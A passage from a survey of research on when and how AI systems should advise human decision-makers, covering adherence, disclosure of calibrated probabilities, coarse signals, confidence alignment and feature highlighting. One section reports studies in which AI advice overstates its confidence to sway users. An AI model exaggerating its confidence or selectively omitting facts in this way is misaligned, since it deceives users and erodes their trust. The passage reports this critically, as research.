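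Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested more directly whether withholding advice changes how people respond to later advice. In their preregistered experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, first alone and then after hearing from an AI. In one group, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle. Both groups ended with the same two decisions, on which the AI always gave sound advice.

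| Acceptance of advice on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who considered themselves expert (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but the fall among non-experts alone is not. Compliance with the same advice therefore depends on what the program did earlier and on who is using it. Whether people believed they were experts predicted their response, but how accurate they were did not.

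Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise in acceptance among self-described experts to a lighter mental burden, since these people have fewer recommendations to weigh against their own opinion. The experts did report less burden, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference. Experts who always received advice became less willing to accept it over time, while those who sometimes received none did not. This suggests that occasionally withholding advice may keep people from starting to ignore the program.

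Researchers can randomise recommendations outside the laboratory. Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial that randomly determined whether a judge saw a program's recommendations in each case. The recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions on cash bail. Replacing the judge with the program's risk score or with a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate. Such a trial can also help a court decide in which cases to provide recommendations.

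Della Penna warns against drawing conclusions about the treatments themselves from such trials when recommendations rarely change what people do, because the data then contain little information about the effect of imposing a treatment. The proposed method checks for this problem and reports wide ranges of uncertainty where the data are too weak. It can still identify which recommendation leads to better outcomes, because this doesn't require knowing the effect of the treatment itself.

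### When people follow only some of the advice

Many organisations know roughly how often people follow recommendations but not in which cases. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, build this rate into the design. In their model, the person follows each recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise does what they usually do:

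actual behaviour = θ × recommended behaviour + (1 − θ) × usual behaviour.

When decisions don't affect each other, the best recommendation doesn't depend on the adherence rate θ. If treatment is better than no treatment, the program should recommend it whether people follow the advice 90% of the time or 10%. Adherence matters when one decision affects the next, because a person may follow the first piece of advice and then ignore the second.

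Suppose the usual treatment is worth 100. A new drug is worth 110 if the doctor adjusts the dose a week later in an unfamiliar way, and 0 if the doctor follows their normal practice. The doctor follows each recommendation 80% of the time. If the program recommends the new drug, a fifth of patients get the usual treatment anyway. The rest get the new drug, which is worth 88 on average because the doctor adjusts the dose correctly only 80% of the time. The overall average is 90.4, so the program does better by recommending the usual treatment. The new drug is the better recommendation only if the doctor follows more than about 91% of recommendations.

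Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use an example with this structure to prove that a program that ignores adherence can do arbitrarily worse than no program. If the program accounts for adherence and θ is known, it never does worse than people's usual behaviour, because it can always recommend that behaviour. In a simulation of when to repair a machine, with operators whose usual behaviour was never to repair it, a program that assumed perfect adherence lost up to 13.3% of the achievable return, but lost nothing when adherence was at least 88%. When the operators already repaired the machine after it broke, the largest loss was about 4%. The danger therefore depends on both how often people ignore the advice and what they do instead.

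This model uses a single adherence rate, which treats departures from advice as noise, so it leaves out the doctor who overrides a recommendation because of something in the examination room. That is why adherence doesn't matter for separate decisions in this model, while selective compliance reverses the best recommendation in the example of the 100 patients. McLaughlin and Spiess's framework allows for selective compliance but covers one decision at a time, so it leaves out the danger of half-followed plans. A program that advises on a course of treatment would have to consider both problems.

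The best recommendations in the adherence model remain best even if the person chooses when to follow them in the most harmful way possible, provided the person still follows each one with probability at least θ. This gives some protection to a designer who suspects that departures from the advice aren't random, but the worst-case assumption does not account for departures that improve the decision.

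*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds the option of giving no advice. In its model, adherence can differ between situations and recommendations, and the program learns it from experience. One method starts by assuming that people always follow advice, then lowers its estimates of adherence when they don't. Another applies a penalty β to each piece of advice, to reflect the annoyance of constant interruptions. The program then gives advice only if starting to advise now would gain at least β compared with leaving the person alone for the rest of the task. It gives none when the person is already doing well or is unlikely to follow it. Raising β gradually limits advice to the most important moments.

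### Waiting for the person's first judgement

A program can learn more about when to give advice by asking the person to decide first. The person's initial decision reveals something about U, the private information, and shows whether they disagree with the program. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an advisor that uses the person's confidence to estimate whether they would accept advice that contradicts them, and withholds the advice when its expected benefit is too small to justify giving it.

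Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a simpler system with 1,096 paid online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant judged 50 criminal defendants, estimating how likely each was to break the terms of their pretrial release. An existing algorithm made the same prediction without using the defendant's race or gender. Noti and Chen trained a second program on 6,250 earlier estimates by 250 people to identify cases where the algorithm's prediction was likely to be more accurate than the person's estimate. Participants saw the algorithm's prediction only in those cases and could then revise their estimate.

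The researchers compared this system with four alternatives. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all defendants. The last column shows how often people adopted the algorithm's exact figure when it differed from their own.

| When participants saw the advice | Score | Advice adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random, in about a third of cases | 0.755 | 68% |
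| Always, after their first estimate | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the trained program expected it to help (37% of cases) | 0.781 | 74% |
| Exactly when the algorithm was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72% |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 | – |

Choosing when to give advice was significantly better than always giving it. Withholding advice at random was worse, so the benefit didn't come only from giving less advice. The fifth row is an upper limit that no real system could reach, because it requires knowing what each defendant will do. In that group, the appearance of advice was also a reliable sign that the first estimate was worse than the algorithm's.

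The absolute gain was small. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78, the same as people using the trained program. Noti and Chen also report a score based on absolute error instead of squared error, on which people using the trained program scored 0.622 and the algorithm about 0.60. That isn't convincing evidence of complementarity, because this score rewards extreme answers. Answering 0% for every defendant would have scored about 0.67, better than every group and the algorithm.

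The system also changed which mistakes people made. When the researchers counted estimates above 30% as high risk, people using the trained program wrongly classified 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% for people who always saw advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% for people who always saw advice. A court that worried mainly about missed cases might prefer constant advice, even though it scored lower overall. The training target treated all errors alike, so it did not account for such a preference.

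Noti and Chen found that participants who happened to receive random advice less often were more likely to follow it, which they call a scarcity effect. The results of Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that this may not apply to everyone, since withholding advice raised acceptance only among people who considered themselves experts. If scarcity made the advice seem more valuable, one would also expect withholding it to increase these people's confidence in the AI, but the study found no sign of this.

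Constant advice also changed people's own first estimates, which matters for complementarity. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero. People without advice did so in 10.5% of their estimates, and those estimates were more accurate than their estimates overall. Participants who always saw the algorithm's predictions almost stopped giving zeros, even in their first estimates, while those using the trained program still gave them 11% of the time. If people learn to imitate the algorithm, their first judgement contains less of their own information, and the program loses the signal it needs to select when to give advice.

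## Deciding how much of the algorithm's assessment to disclose

When a program gives advice, the designer has to choose how precise the message should be. If the program estimates a 63% chance that a statement is true, it could show that figure, a broad band or just "probably true". An ideal Bayesian decision-maker would always want the exact figure. Real people sometimes make better decisions with a cruder message, as did the doctor whose beliefs moved only half as far as the evidence warranted.

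There are infinitely many possible disclosure policies, so nobody can test them all. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a way to find the best one by measuring a single curve. Their method, first published in 2025 and revised in August 2026, covers yes-or-no judgements and allows selective automation.

### One curve in place of many experiments

Let V(x) be the share of cases people get right when the program shows them a calibrated probability x. (In this section, x is a probability, not a kind of case.) V reflects everything that affects people's decisions, including their private information, their effort and their mistakes in updating. The designer doesn't need to separate these influences.

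Suppose a program gives half of all statements a 40% chance of being true and the other half an 80% chance. The table shows how often people would be right when shown each figure, and how often the program would be right on its own.

| Probability x | People's accuracy, V(x) | Program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 60% |
| 60% | 66% | 60% |
| 80% | 77% | 80% |

If the program shows both figures, people get 71% right, the average of 65% and 77%. If it hides them, people know only that 60% of all statements are true, and they get 66% right. Disclosure leads to higher accuracy because V is convex, and the point at 60% lies below the straight line joining the other two. Merging messages moves people from that line down to the curve, so it can never raise accuracy when V is convex.

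At 80%, people do worse than the program. The program should therefore decide those statements itself and leave the rest to people, which raises overall accuracy to 72.5%.

More generally, a designer can produce any set of calibrated messages that results from merging the program's own probabilities. If a person must make every decision, the best policy maximises the average of V(x) over the messages. If the program may decide some cases, the best policy maximises the average of

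W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x},

where the larger of x and 1 − x is the program's accuracy. For a Bayesian decision-maker, V(x) is never below the program's accuracy, so automation never improves accuracy.

Hiding information can help when V isn't convex. The doctor in the earlier example is 95% accurate after examining a patient, but does the examination only if it raises accuracy by at least 10 points. When shown a probability of 10% or 90%, the doctor skips the examination and is right 90% of the time. If the program gives half the patients 10% and the other half 90% but hides these figures, the doctor puts every patient at 50% and examines them all. Accuracy is then 5 points higher than if the figures were shown, but the examinations take more effort.

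An organisation that already displays calibrated probabilities can estimate V from its records if it learns the correct answers. It can then predict how other policies would perform without trying each one.

### What the method assumes

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys. "Likely true" must therefore lead to the same accuracy as "81%" if both convey the same chance. A message of 70% must also have the same effect whether the program calculated exactly 70% or the designer merged equal numbers of cases at 50% and 90%.

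This holds for a Bayesian whose private information is independent of the program's, conditional on the truth. It also holds for someone who gives independent evidence too much or too little weight, as in Grether's formula, or who puts in less effort when the program's confidence is high.

The assumption that a single curve relates the program's report to a person's accuracy usually fails when the person and the program share information. In the extreme case, they have exactly the same information. If the program reports 50% because this information gives no indication of whether a statement is true, the person can only guess and is right half the time. But if it reports 50% because the designer has merged statements the information shows to be false with ones it shows to be true, the person can tell them apart and is always right. The same report then goes with two levels of accuracy, so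 no single curve can describe this person. The assumption would also be doubtful in the radiology experiment, where doctors and the AI used the same X-rays.

Full disclosure can remain the best policy even when the assumption fails, as long as merging messages still never raises accuracy. However, the prediction of how well people will do with messages they haven't seen before no longer holds.

### The fact-checking experiment

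Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements from FEVEROUS, a database of true and false claims drawn from Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants, recruited on Prolific, could search the web and had a Google link on each screen. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, which had no internet access. The researchers converted its raw scores into calibrated probabilities.

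Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification. They could also win another $20, and their chance of winning rose with the accuracy of the probabilities they reported. They saw the correct answer after each statement, so they could learn how much to trust the AI and themselves.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability. They classified 73.5% correctly, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but the two did well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. The estimated curve was approximately convex, and a statistical test didn't reject convexity. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide outside the range from 33% to 69% and show people its exact probability inside that range.

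In the second stage, 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies in random order. The table compares their accuracy with the predictions from the first stage. Under the two policies with automation, the figures include the statements the AI decided.

| Policy | What people saw | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure with automation | Exact probability, on statements from 33% to 69% | 75.1% | 74.9% |
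| Automation without disclosure | Only the average of 57%, on statements from about 40% to 68% | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Three-level signal | 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Disclosure alone | Exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| No help | Only the overall share of true statements, 65% | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Disclosure with automation beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and disclosure alone by 2.6. But showing people the AI's probability on the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Those probabilities were between 33% and 69%, which doesn't tell people much. Disclosure alone, where people made every decision with the AI's help, did worse than the AI alone. Only dividing the statements between people and the AI produced complementarity, a result better than either alone.

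Dividing the work also saved time. With disclosure alone, people spent about 45 seconds per statement. Automation without disclosure cut the average over all statements to 16 seconds, because people never saw the ones the AI decided.

If a person has to make every decision, the AI's probability is worth showing, since showing it raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3% in the experiment. A three-level signal did just as well as the exact figure. Some courts already use tools that report risk in broad bands. The experiment expressed its three levels as probabilities, so it didn't test whether colours or phrases such as "likely true" would work equally well.

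### How good the predictions were

Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the observed result, but the errors were probably not all due to chance. A joint test of the differences from the first-stage predictions gives a p-value of 0.01. This is partly because people in the second stage were slightly less accurate even under the same policy. With the curve re-estimated from second-stage data, the joint test no longer showed a significant difference (p = 0.17).

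The prediction for people without help was still too low by about 2 points. Statements that the AI was confident about were probably also a little easier for people, although the method assumes they were not. But people's unaided assessments were only weakly correlated with the AI's, at 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones.

The method predicted accuracy much better than a common alternative, which is to measure people's unaided accuracy on each group of cases and assume that it will stay the same. For the low and high bands of the three-level signal, the curve predicted 73% and 79%, and people scored 73% and 78%. The alternative would have predicted 61% and 74%, because it does not account for how learning a statement's band changed people's answers.

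More elaborate designs did little better. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with each person's own assessment reached 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for disclosure with automation. Separate policies for more and less skilled people, or for more and less overconfident ones, would have added at most about half a percentage point.

### Overconfidence and lost effort

People gained less from the AI's probability than they could have, and Agarwal and colleagues traced most of the shortfall to overconfidence. In Grether's formula, participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6. They therefore treated private evidence with odds of 2 to 1 as if the odds were about 3 to 1. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true.

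Correct updating would have raised accuracy by an estimated 2.2 points. Removing overconfidence alone would have added 1.7 points, while removing the tendency to give the AI too little weight would have added only 0.1. Urging these people to trust the AI more would therefore not address the main problem, which was overconfidence in their own judgment.

The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI far too little weight but weren't overconfident in their own reading. This may be because professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. The analysis of overconfidence also wasn't pre-registered, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule.

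Seeing the AI's probability also reduced people's effort. They used outside sources for 63% of statements when they saw it and 69% when they didn't. They spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. The harm was small and was clearest for statements the AI rated below 25%, where people's own evidence became 2.7 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer.

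This loss of effort was too weak to make hiding information worthwhile, but it may be stronger elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues cite a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters put in nearly 40% less effort with a more precise AI and made better decisions with a less precise one.

### What changes when the AI improves

Because V describes people, the researchers could combine it with a newer model's probabilities to predict the best policy without a new experiment. They did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements.

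| Model | AI alone | People decide with full disclosure | Disclosure with automation | Share left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With web search, Sol would still leave about one statement in seven to people, but this would add less than half a point to overall accuracy. People are only slightly more accurate on most of those statements, because they lie near the edges of the range where people do better. Requiring a person to make every decision would now lower accuracy by more than 3 points.

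The calculation assumes that people would be as accurate on statements Sol is uncertain about as they were on statements GPT-4o was uncertain about. This may overestimate people's accuracy. In the experiment, they could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, so they could find information it lacked. If Sol is still uncertain after searching, a person's own search is less likely to settle whether the statement is true.

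The database also contains errors. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer, and in 12 of them the official answer was wrong or ambiguous. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%. People may still have a lot to add in tasks where they can observe things the AI can't, such as a patient's exhaustion.

### When a yes or no beats the full probability

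A simpler message clearly beat full disclosure in an experiment with 149 US loan specialists, who averaged 12 years of experience. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked them to approve or reject real past applications to the lender Home Credit. Each specialist made ten practice decisions and then ten under each of five conditions, earning 10 cents per correct decision. About 66% of the applicants had repaid on time.

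The AI estimated each applicant's probability of repaying. Depending on the condition, specialists saw the exact probability, a message saying whether it was above or below a threshold, or no AI output.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Exact probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

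The message with a 50% threshold beat the exact probability by 4 points, or by 2.9 when the researchers compared decisions on the same applications. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with it. The other thresholds gave no such benefit, so the gain didn't come just from simplifying the message.

Disclosing less detail can improve decisions. Suppose the AI has used everything in an application and puts the applicant's chance of repaying at 55%, so approval is the right decision. A specialist has doubts after reading the same application and treats them as independent evidence of 2 to 1 against repayment. This lowers the estimate to 38%, and the specialist rejects the applicant. Now suppose the AI discloses only that the chance is above 50%, and applicants in that group repay 80% of the time on average. The same doubts lower the specialist's estimate from 80% to 67%, and the specialist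 approves the applicant.

The simpler message can also do harm. A specialist with stronger doubts, at 5 to 1 against the applicant, would approve if shown the AI's estimate of 95%, but reject if shown only "above 50%". Whether the simpler message helps more than it harms depends on how many cases of each kind there are. In the experiment, the 50% message mainly prevented wrong rejections, especially when specialists were unsure after reading the application.

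Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, under mild conditions on how people update their beliefs, the best message would be a yes or a no if the designer knew what the person believed about each case. Without that knowledge, the best threshold for a yes-or-no message is close to the automation benchmark, which here is to approve above 50%. This requires that small changes in the threshold hardly affect who follows the message, and that the cases in which people follow it resemble the rest. The second requirement fails in McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment, where people followed the algorithm mainly for applicants who weren't engineers. That is why the automation benchmark was good advice for the loan specialists but not for the people hiring.

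### Why the two experiments disagree

The main difference is that the fact-checkers could find new evidence on the web, whereas the loan specialists saw only information that the AI had already used. The specialists' own judgement added no information beyond the AI's probability, so their best possible decision was always to follow the AI, which would have been right 82% of the time.

People with useful private information need the AI's exact probability to know when that information should prevail, but for people with none, the message only has to persuade them to agree with the AI. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis as if agreement with the AI were the goal, the best policy became a two-way signal that divides statements at about 52%. Their participants' behaviour therefore supports either disclosing the exact probability or using a two-way signal, depending on the goal.

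The theories also make different assumptions. Dreyfuss and Hoong allow the person's information to overlap with the AI's, which usually rules out a single V(x). They mainly require that a higher signal never makes the person less inclined to say yes. Agarwal and colleagues instead require that the probability in the message determine accuracy.

The wording might also explain part of the difference. The loan specialists saw the word "yes" or "no", which sounds like a recommendation, while the fact-checkers always saw a number. Neither experiment varied the wording while keeping the information the same.

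Even with the best message, the loan specialists did 8 points worse than the AI alone. A lender that cared only about accuracy would automate the decision, but Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that legal liability gives lenders a strong reason to keep people involved. When the specialists could choose, 69 asked for the exact probability, but 45 asked for a two-way message and 35 for no AI help.

Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated from the specialists' past decisions, only ten per person under each condition, that giving each person the most suitable threshold would add another 2.5 points. In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a follow-up experiment that compares personal thresholds with a single threshold for everyone.

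### Exaggerating the program's confidence

A designer might be tempted to overstate a probability if people respond too weakly to it. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested overstatement on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities from photographs, detecting sarcasm and guessing people's incomes. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then revise their answer.

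The researchers first collected thousands of responses to honest advice. People changed their answer only about half the time, so the researchers trained one model to predict whether someone would respond and another to predict by how much. They then looked for the exaggeration that would most improve the final answers. If L is the logarithm of the honest odds in favour of the recommended answer, the advice displays

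α · L + β.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the algorithm reports its actual confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, it reports 80% when its actual confidence is 60%, and 92% when its actual confidence is 80%. The recommended answer never changes.

In a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, advice that overstated the AI's confidence improved people's final answers, judged by both accuracy and confidence. Participants never learned whether individual answers were right, so they couldn't easily discover the exaggeration. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time. Overstating confidence also makes wrong advice more persuasive. The researchers acknowledge that their method can mislead users and advise against using it in practice.

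Agarwal and colleagues calculated how exaggerating the algorithm's assessments would affect accuracy in fact-checking, before and after people learned of the exaggeration. A designer who expected people to keep taking the numbers at face value would display 100% whenever the true figure was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was at most 32%. The designer would expect this to produce an accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 73.5% for honest disclosure. But people would eventually learn that "100%" meant anything from 75% upwards. They would then correct for the exaggeration, but they would still lack the detail it hid, and accuracy would fall to 73.3%.

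The direct loss is small, but the policy gains nothing in the long run, and people may stop trusting the program. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance* (2024) found that both overconfident and underconfident AI led to worse joint results, because people relied on bad advice or ignored good advice. Telling people about the miscalibration didn't improve the results.

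A two-way message, such as "above 50%" or "below 50%", also hides detail, but it doesn't depend on deception, because it remains true after people learn exactly how the program produces it. Showing 92% when the real figure is 80% works only on people who don't know about the change, like the loan manager in Xu and Dean's example.

### Matching the person's own confidence

Honest, calibrated numbers can still be hard to use. Suppose a doctor either suspects a disease or doesn't, and a program then gives a probability. Treatment makes sense only if the true chance of disease is above 70%. The records of 40 patients look like this:

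| Program's probability | Doctor suspects the disease | Doctor doesn't suspect it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 of 10 are ill | 0 of 10 are ill |
| 60% | 6 of 10 are ill | 6 of 10 are ill |

The program is calibrated, since 8 of the 20 patients given a 40% probability of illness are ill, as are 12 of the 20 given 60%. The doctor's suspicion is also informative. But among the patients the doctor suspects are ill, those at 40% are more likely to be ill than those at 60%. The doctor should therefore treat the suspected patients at 40% and leave those at 60% untreated. Any doctor who becomes more willing to treat as the program's probability rises will get this wrong. This pattern can arise when the doctor's suspicion adds new information in the 40% group but only repeats information the program has already used in the 60% group.

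Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez showed in 2023 that, because of cases like this, sensible people may never reach the best decisions with calibrated probabilities. They proposed a further requirement called human alignment, under which the true chance of the event must never fall when either the person's or the program's confidence rises and the other's doesn't fall. Exaggerating the program's probabilities without changing their order can't create alignment, since the requirement concerns only their order.

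With enough records, the hospital could fix the problem above by calculating a separate probability for each cell of the table. The program would then report 80% or 60% for patients the doctor suspects and 0% or 60% for the others, and the doctor could treat anyone above 70%. The doctor would have to give an opinion before the program reports a probability.

Alignment also makes it easier to learn how to use a program. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that under perfect alignment the best rule has one threshold on the program's confidence for each level of the person's own confidence. A doctor who is worried might treat when the program's confidence is above 30%, and one who isn't might wait for 80%. If the doctor has 5 levels of confidence and the program has 100, the doctor needs to learn only 5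 thresholds instead of the right decision for each of 500 combinations.

They measure the cost of learning by regret, the total payoff lost compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. Let T be the number of cases, h the number of levels of human confidence and b the number of levels the program uses. Without alignment, in the hardest situations, regret grows at least in proportion to

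√(h · b · T).

With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps it to at most the order of

√(h · T · log T),

which no longer depends on how finely the program divides its probabilities. For each level of the person's confidence, the method looks back at past cases and uses the threshold that would have worked best.

The earlier example of 20 patients and two calibrated sources meets the alignment requirement. Averaging the two probabilities misclassified four patients, but a doctor with a separate threshold for each level of confidence would classify all 20 correctly. Alignment therefore makes a good rule simple, but it does not ensure that people will find it.

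Perfect alignment is unlikely in practice. Using data from two experiments with people, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that a learner that assumes perfect alignment can still do better than one that doesn't, provided a weaker form of alignment holds. The learner was an algorithm, so these tests don't show how quickly people would learn the thresholds. Earlier experiments found that people made better decisions when the program's confidence was more closely aligned with their own, but this was a correlation.

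The learning method also requires the outcome to be known whichever decision the person makes. A doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive will later see whether they were the right choice, but a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

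## Choosing which facts to show, and teaching through them

A program can also help by pointing to facts and leaving the decision to the person. A doctor may have time to read only five entries in a long patient file, and a program with the whole file can choose which five. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, call this highlighting.

They see two advantages in showing the doctor facts rather than a bare recommendation. The doctor can combine the facts with private information, such as a patient's exhaustion, and can check each fact against the file. A summary written by a large language model may contain false statements. If the model only selects entries from the file, each entry is as reliable as the file, but the selection can still mislead by leaving out relevant entries.

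In their model, X consists of many features. The program has access to all of them and chooses a set I of at most k to show, so the message R consists of I and the values of the features in it. The person estimates the remaining features from what they know about how the features are related, and then decides. The program and the person have the same loss function, usually the squared error of the person's estimates.

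### Two ways to read a selection

A sophisticated reader treats the program's choice as evidence. If the program normally shows a heart condition when there is one, a sophisticated doctor finds it reassuring when the message doesn't mention the heart. A naive reader takes in the facts but ignores why the program chose them. Their beliefs about the case are:

- Sophisticated reader: P(X | the values shown, and the program chose to show I)
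- Naive reader: P(X | the values shown)

A rule designed for one kind of reader, sophisticated or naive, can work badly for the other. Suppose a buyer wants to estimate two repair bills for a house, in thousands of dollars. The small bill is 0 or 1, the large bill is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The program has both bills but can show only one. One possible rule is to show the small bill if the house needs exactly one of the repairs, and the large bill otherwise. A sophisticated buyer can always work out both bills from the one shown. For example, if the program shows a small bill of 1, the large bill must be 0. A naive buyer who sees the small bill learns nothing about the large one and guesses its average, 4.5.

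| Rule | Sophisticated buyer's average squared error | Naive buyer's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the bill by the rule above | 0 | 10.25 |
| Always show the large bill | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The naive buyer's error under the first rule grows without limit as the large bill gets larger. Using a rule designed for a naive buyer on a sophisticated one can be just as bad. If each bill is either 0 or 9, the lowest error a program can achieve for a naive buyer is 20.25, for example by always showing the first bill. That rule gives a sophisticated buyer the same error, although a rule like the one above could reduce it to zero.

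Real readers probably fall between naive and sophisticated. In this model, a sophisticated reader does at least as well as a naive one under any rule, so a designer who doesn't know which type to expect can limit the worst case by designing for naive readers.

### Finding the best facts to show

The best rule is also much easier to compute for naive readers. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, even if the program can show only one feature and every feature is a yes or a no. A method that always found this rule quickly could also be used to solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The problem is hard because a sophisticated reader takes a message to stand for all the cases in which the program would send it. Changing the message for one case therefore changes what both the old and new messages mean in other cases.

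For naive readers, the program can treat each case separately. It tries every set of up to k features, works out what the reader would conclude from each, and picks the set with the smallest loss. When k is fixed, this takes polynomial time, which computer scientists usually regard as manageable, but it can still be slow. With 43 features, there are 13,288 sets of up to three, but more than 2.6 billion sets of up to ten.

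A faster method is a greedy algorithm, which adds one feature at a time:

1. Start with no features. Work out what a naive reader would estimate and how far those estimates are from the true values in this case.
2. For each remaining feature, work out what the loss would be if the program showed it as well.
3. Add the feature that reduces the loss most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k features or no remaining feature would reduce the loss.

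Choosing ten features out of 43 this way takes at most 385 checks after the first step.

If the features are unrelated yes-or-no facts, the greedy algorithm is optimal for naive readers, and it shows the biggest surprises. Suppose a medical file covers very many possible findings, each present in 20% of patients, and the program can show a tenth of them. If it always shows the same tenth, the average squared error per finding is 0.144. If it instead goes down a list and shows only the findings that are present until it runs out of room, the error falls to 0.096 for a naive doctor and 0.080 for a sophisticated doctor, who realises that the findings the program skipped are absent.

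### Why more facts can hurt

When features are related, a true fact can move a reader's estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose an engine has fault A, fault B or neither, with equal probability. A mechanic who knows nothing else gives each fault a probability of one third. If the engine has neither fault, the squared error is 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22. If the program then shows that fault A is absent, a naive mechanic raises the probability of fault B to one half, and the error rises to 0.25.

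The mechanic would be better off on average if the program always reported on fault A. But here the program detects that the engine has no fault, so showing nothing is better. A sophisticated mechanic who knew that the program always points out a fault when there is one would conclude from seeing nothing that the engine has no fault, and would make no error.

The greedy algorithm handles this example well when it can show only one fact, because it stops if the next fact would do harm. When it can show two, the same rule leads it to show neither, because either fact alone makes the estimates worse. This is a mistake, since the two facts together would show the mechanic that the engine has neither fault.

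### The housing exercise

Guo and Spiess tried several rules on American Housing Survey data for 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. They used 44 features, including size, number of bathrooms and the owner's estimate of the home's market value. The program could show any feature except that estimate.

A formula simulated the readers by calculating what a naive reader would conclude about each home if they knew the averages and correlations in the data. Half of the loss came from errors about the home's value and half from errors about its other features, with more weight on the features that help to predict value. A reader who sees nothing has a loss of 1.

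| Features shown | Same features for every home | Features chosen for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.249 |
| 5 | 0.473 | 0.205 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 | 0.236 |

The middle column uses a fixed list that also avoids redundant features, so the comparison is fair. With ten features, choosing them separately for each home cut the loss by 58%, to less than the loss from showing all 43. With no limit on the number of features, the greedy algorithm stopped when adding another would increase the loss. It typically showed 25 features and reached a loss of 0.132.

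A simpler rule, which showed the ten features furthest from their averages, scored 0.460. This was worse than the fixed list because the rule did not account for how the features are related.

The greedy algorithm's advantage over full disclosure depends on its access to each home's value when choosing what to show, which a real program might not have. A reader who saw all 43 features knew everything except the value, so the remaining loss of 0.236 came entirely from misjudging it. The algorithm could reduce that error by leaving out facts that would mislead the reader, such as the size of a small home with an unusually high value.

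A program that advises buyers wouldn't know the value in advance. If it had only an estimate based on the same 43 features, a reader who used all 43 correctly would reach the same estimate, and leaving facts out couldn't improve on it. The advantage over a fixed list would probably shrink too.

The simulated readers could also weigh 43 facts at once, which real people can't do. This human limit is the main practical reason for highlighting, and the exercise doesn't measure its effect.

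Sophistication did not help the simulated readers with the real homes. When the greedy algorithm chose three features, sophisticated readers had a loss of 0.264, compared with 0.249 for naive readers. On artificial homes generated from the statistical model the readers used, sophisticated readers did better, with a loss of 0.229 compared with 0.271. Drawing inferences from which features were selected can therefore increase a reader's loss when their picture of the world is slightly wrong.

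Private information makes the design problem harder because the algorithm has no record of what the person has already seen. For sophisticated readers, extra information can only reduce the expected squared error, so a rule that is best for someone with no private information also gives the best guarantee when the designer is unsure what the person knows. The proof doesn't apply to naive readers. Listing the algorithm's inputs helped people who were forecasting sales, and it might make it easier for people with private information to see what they can add.

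### When people learn from what they see

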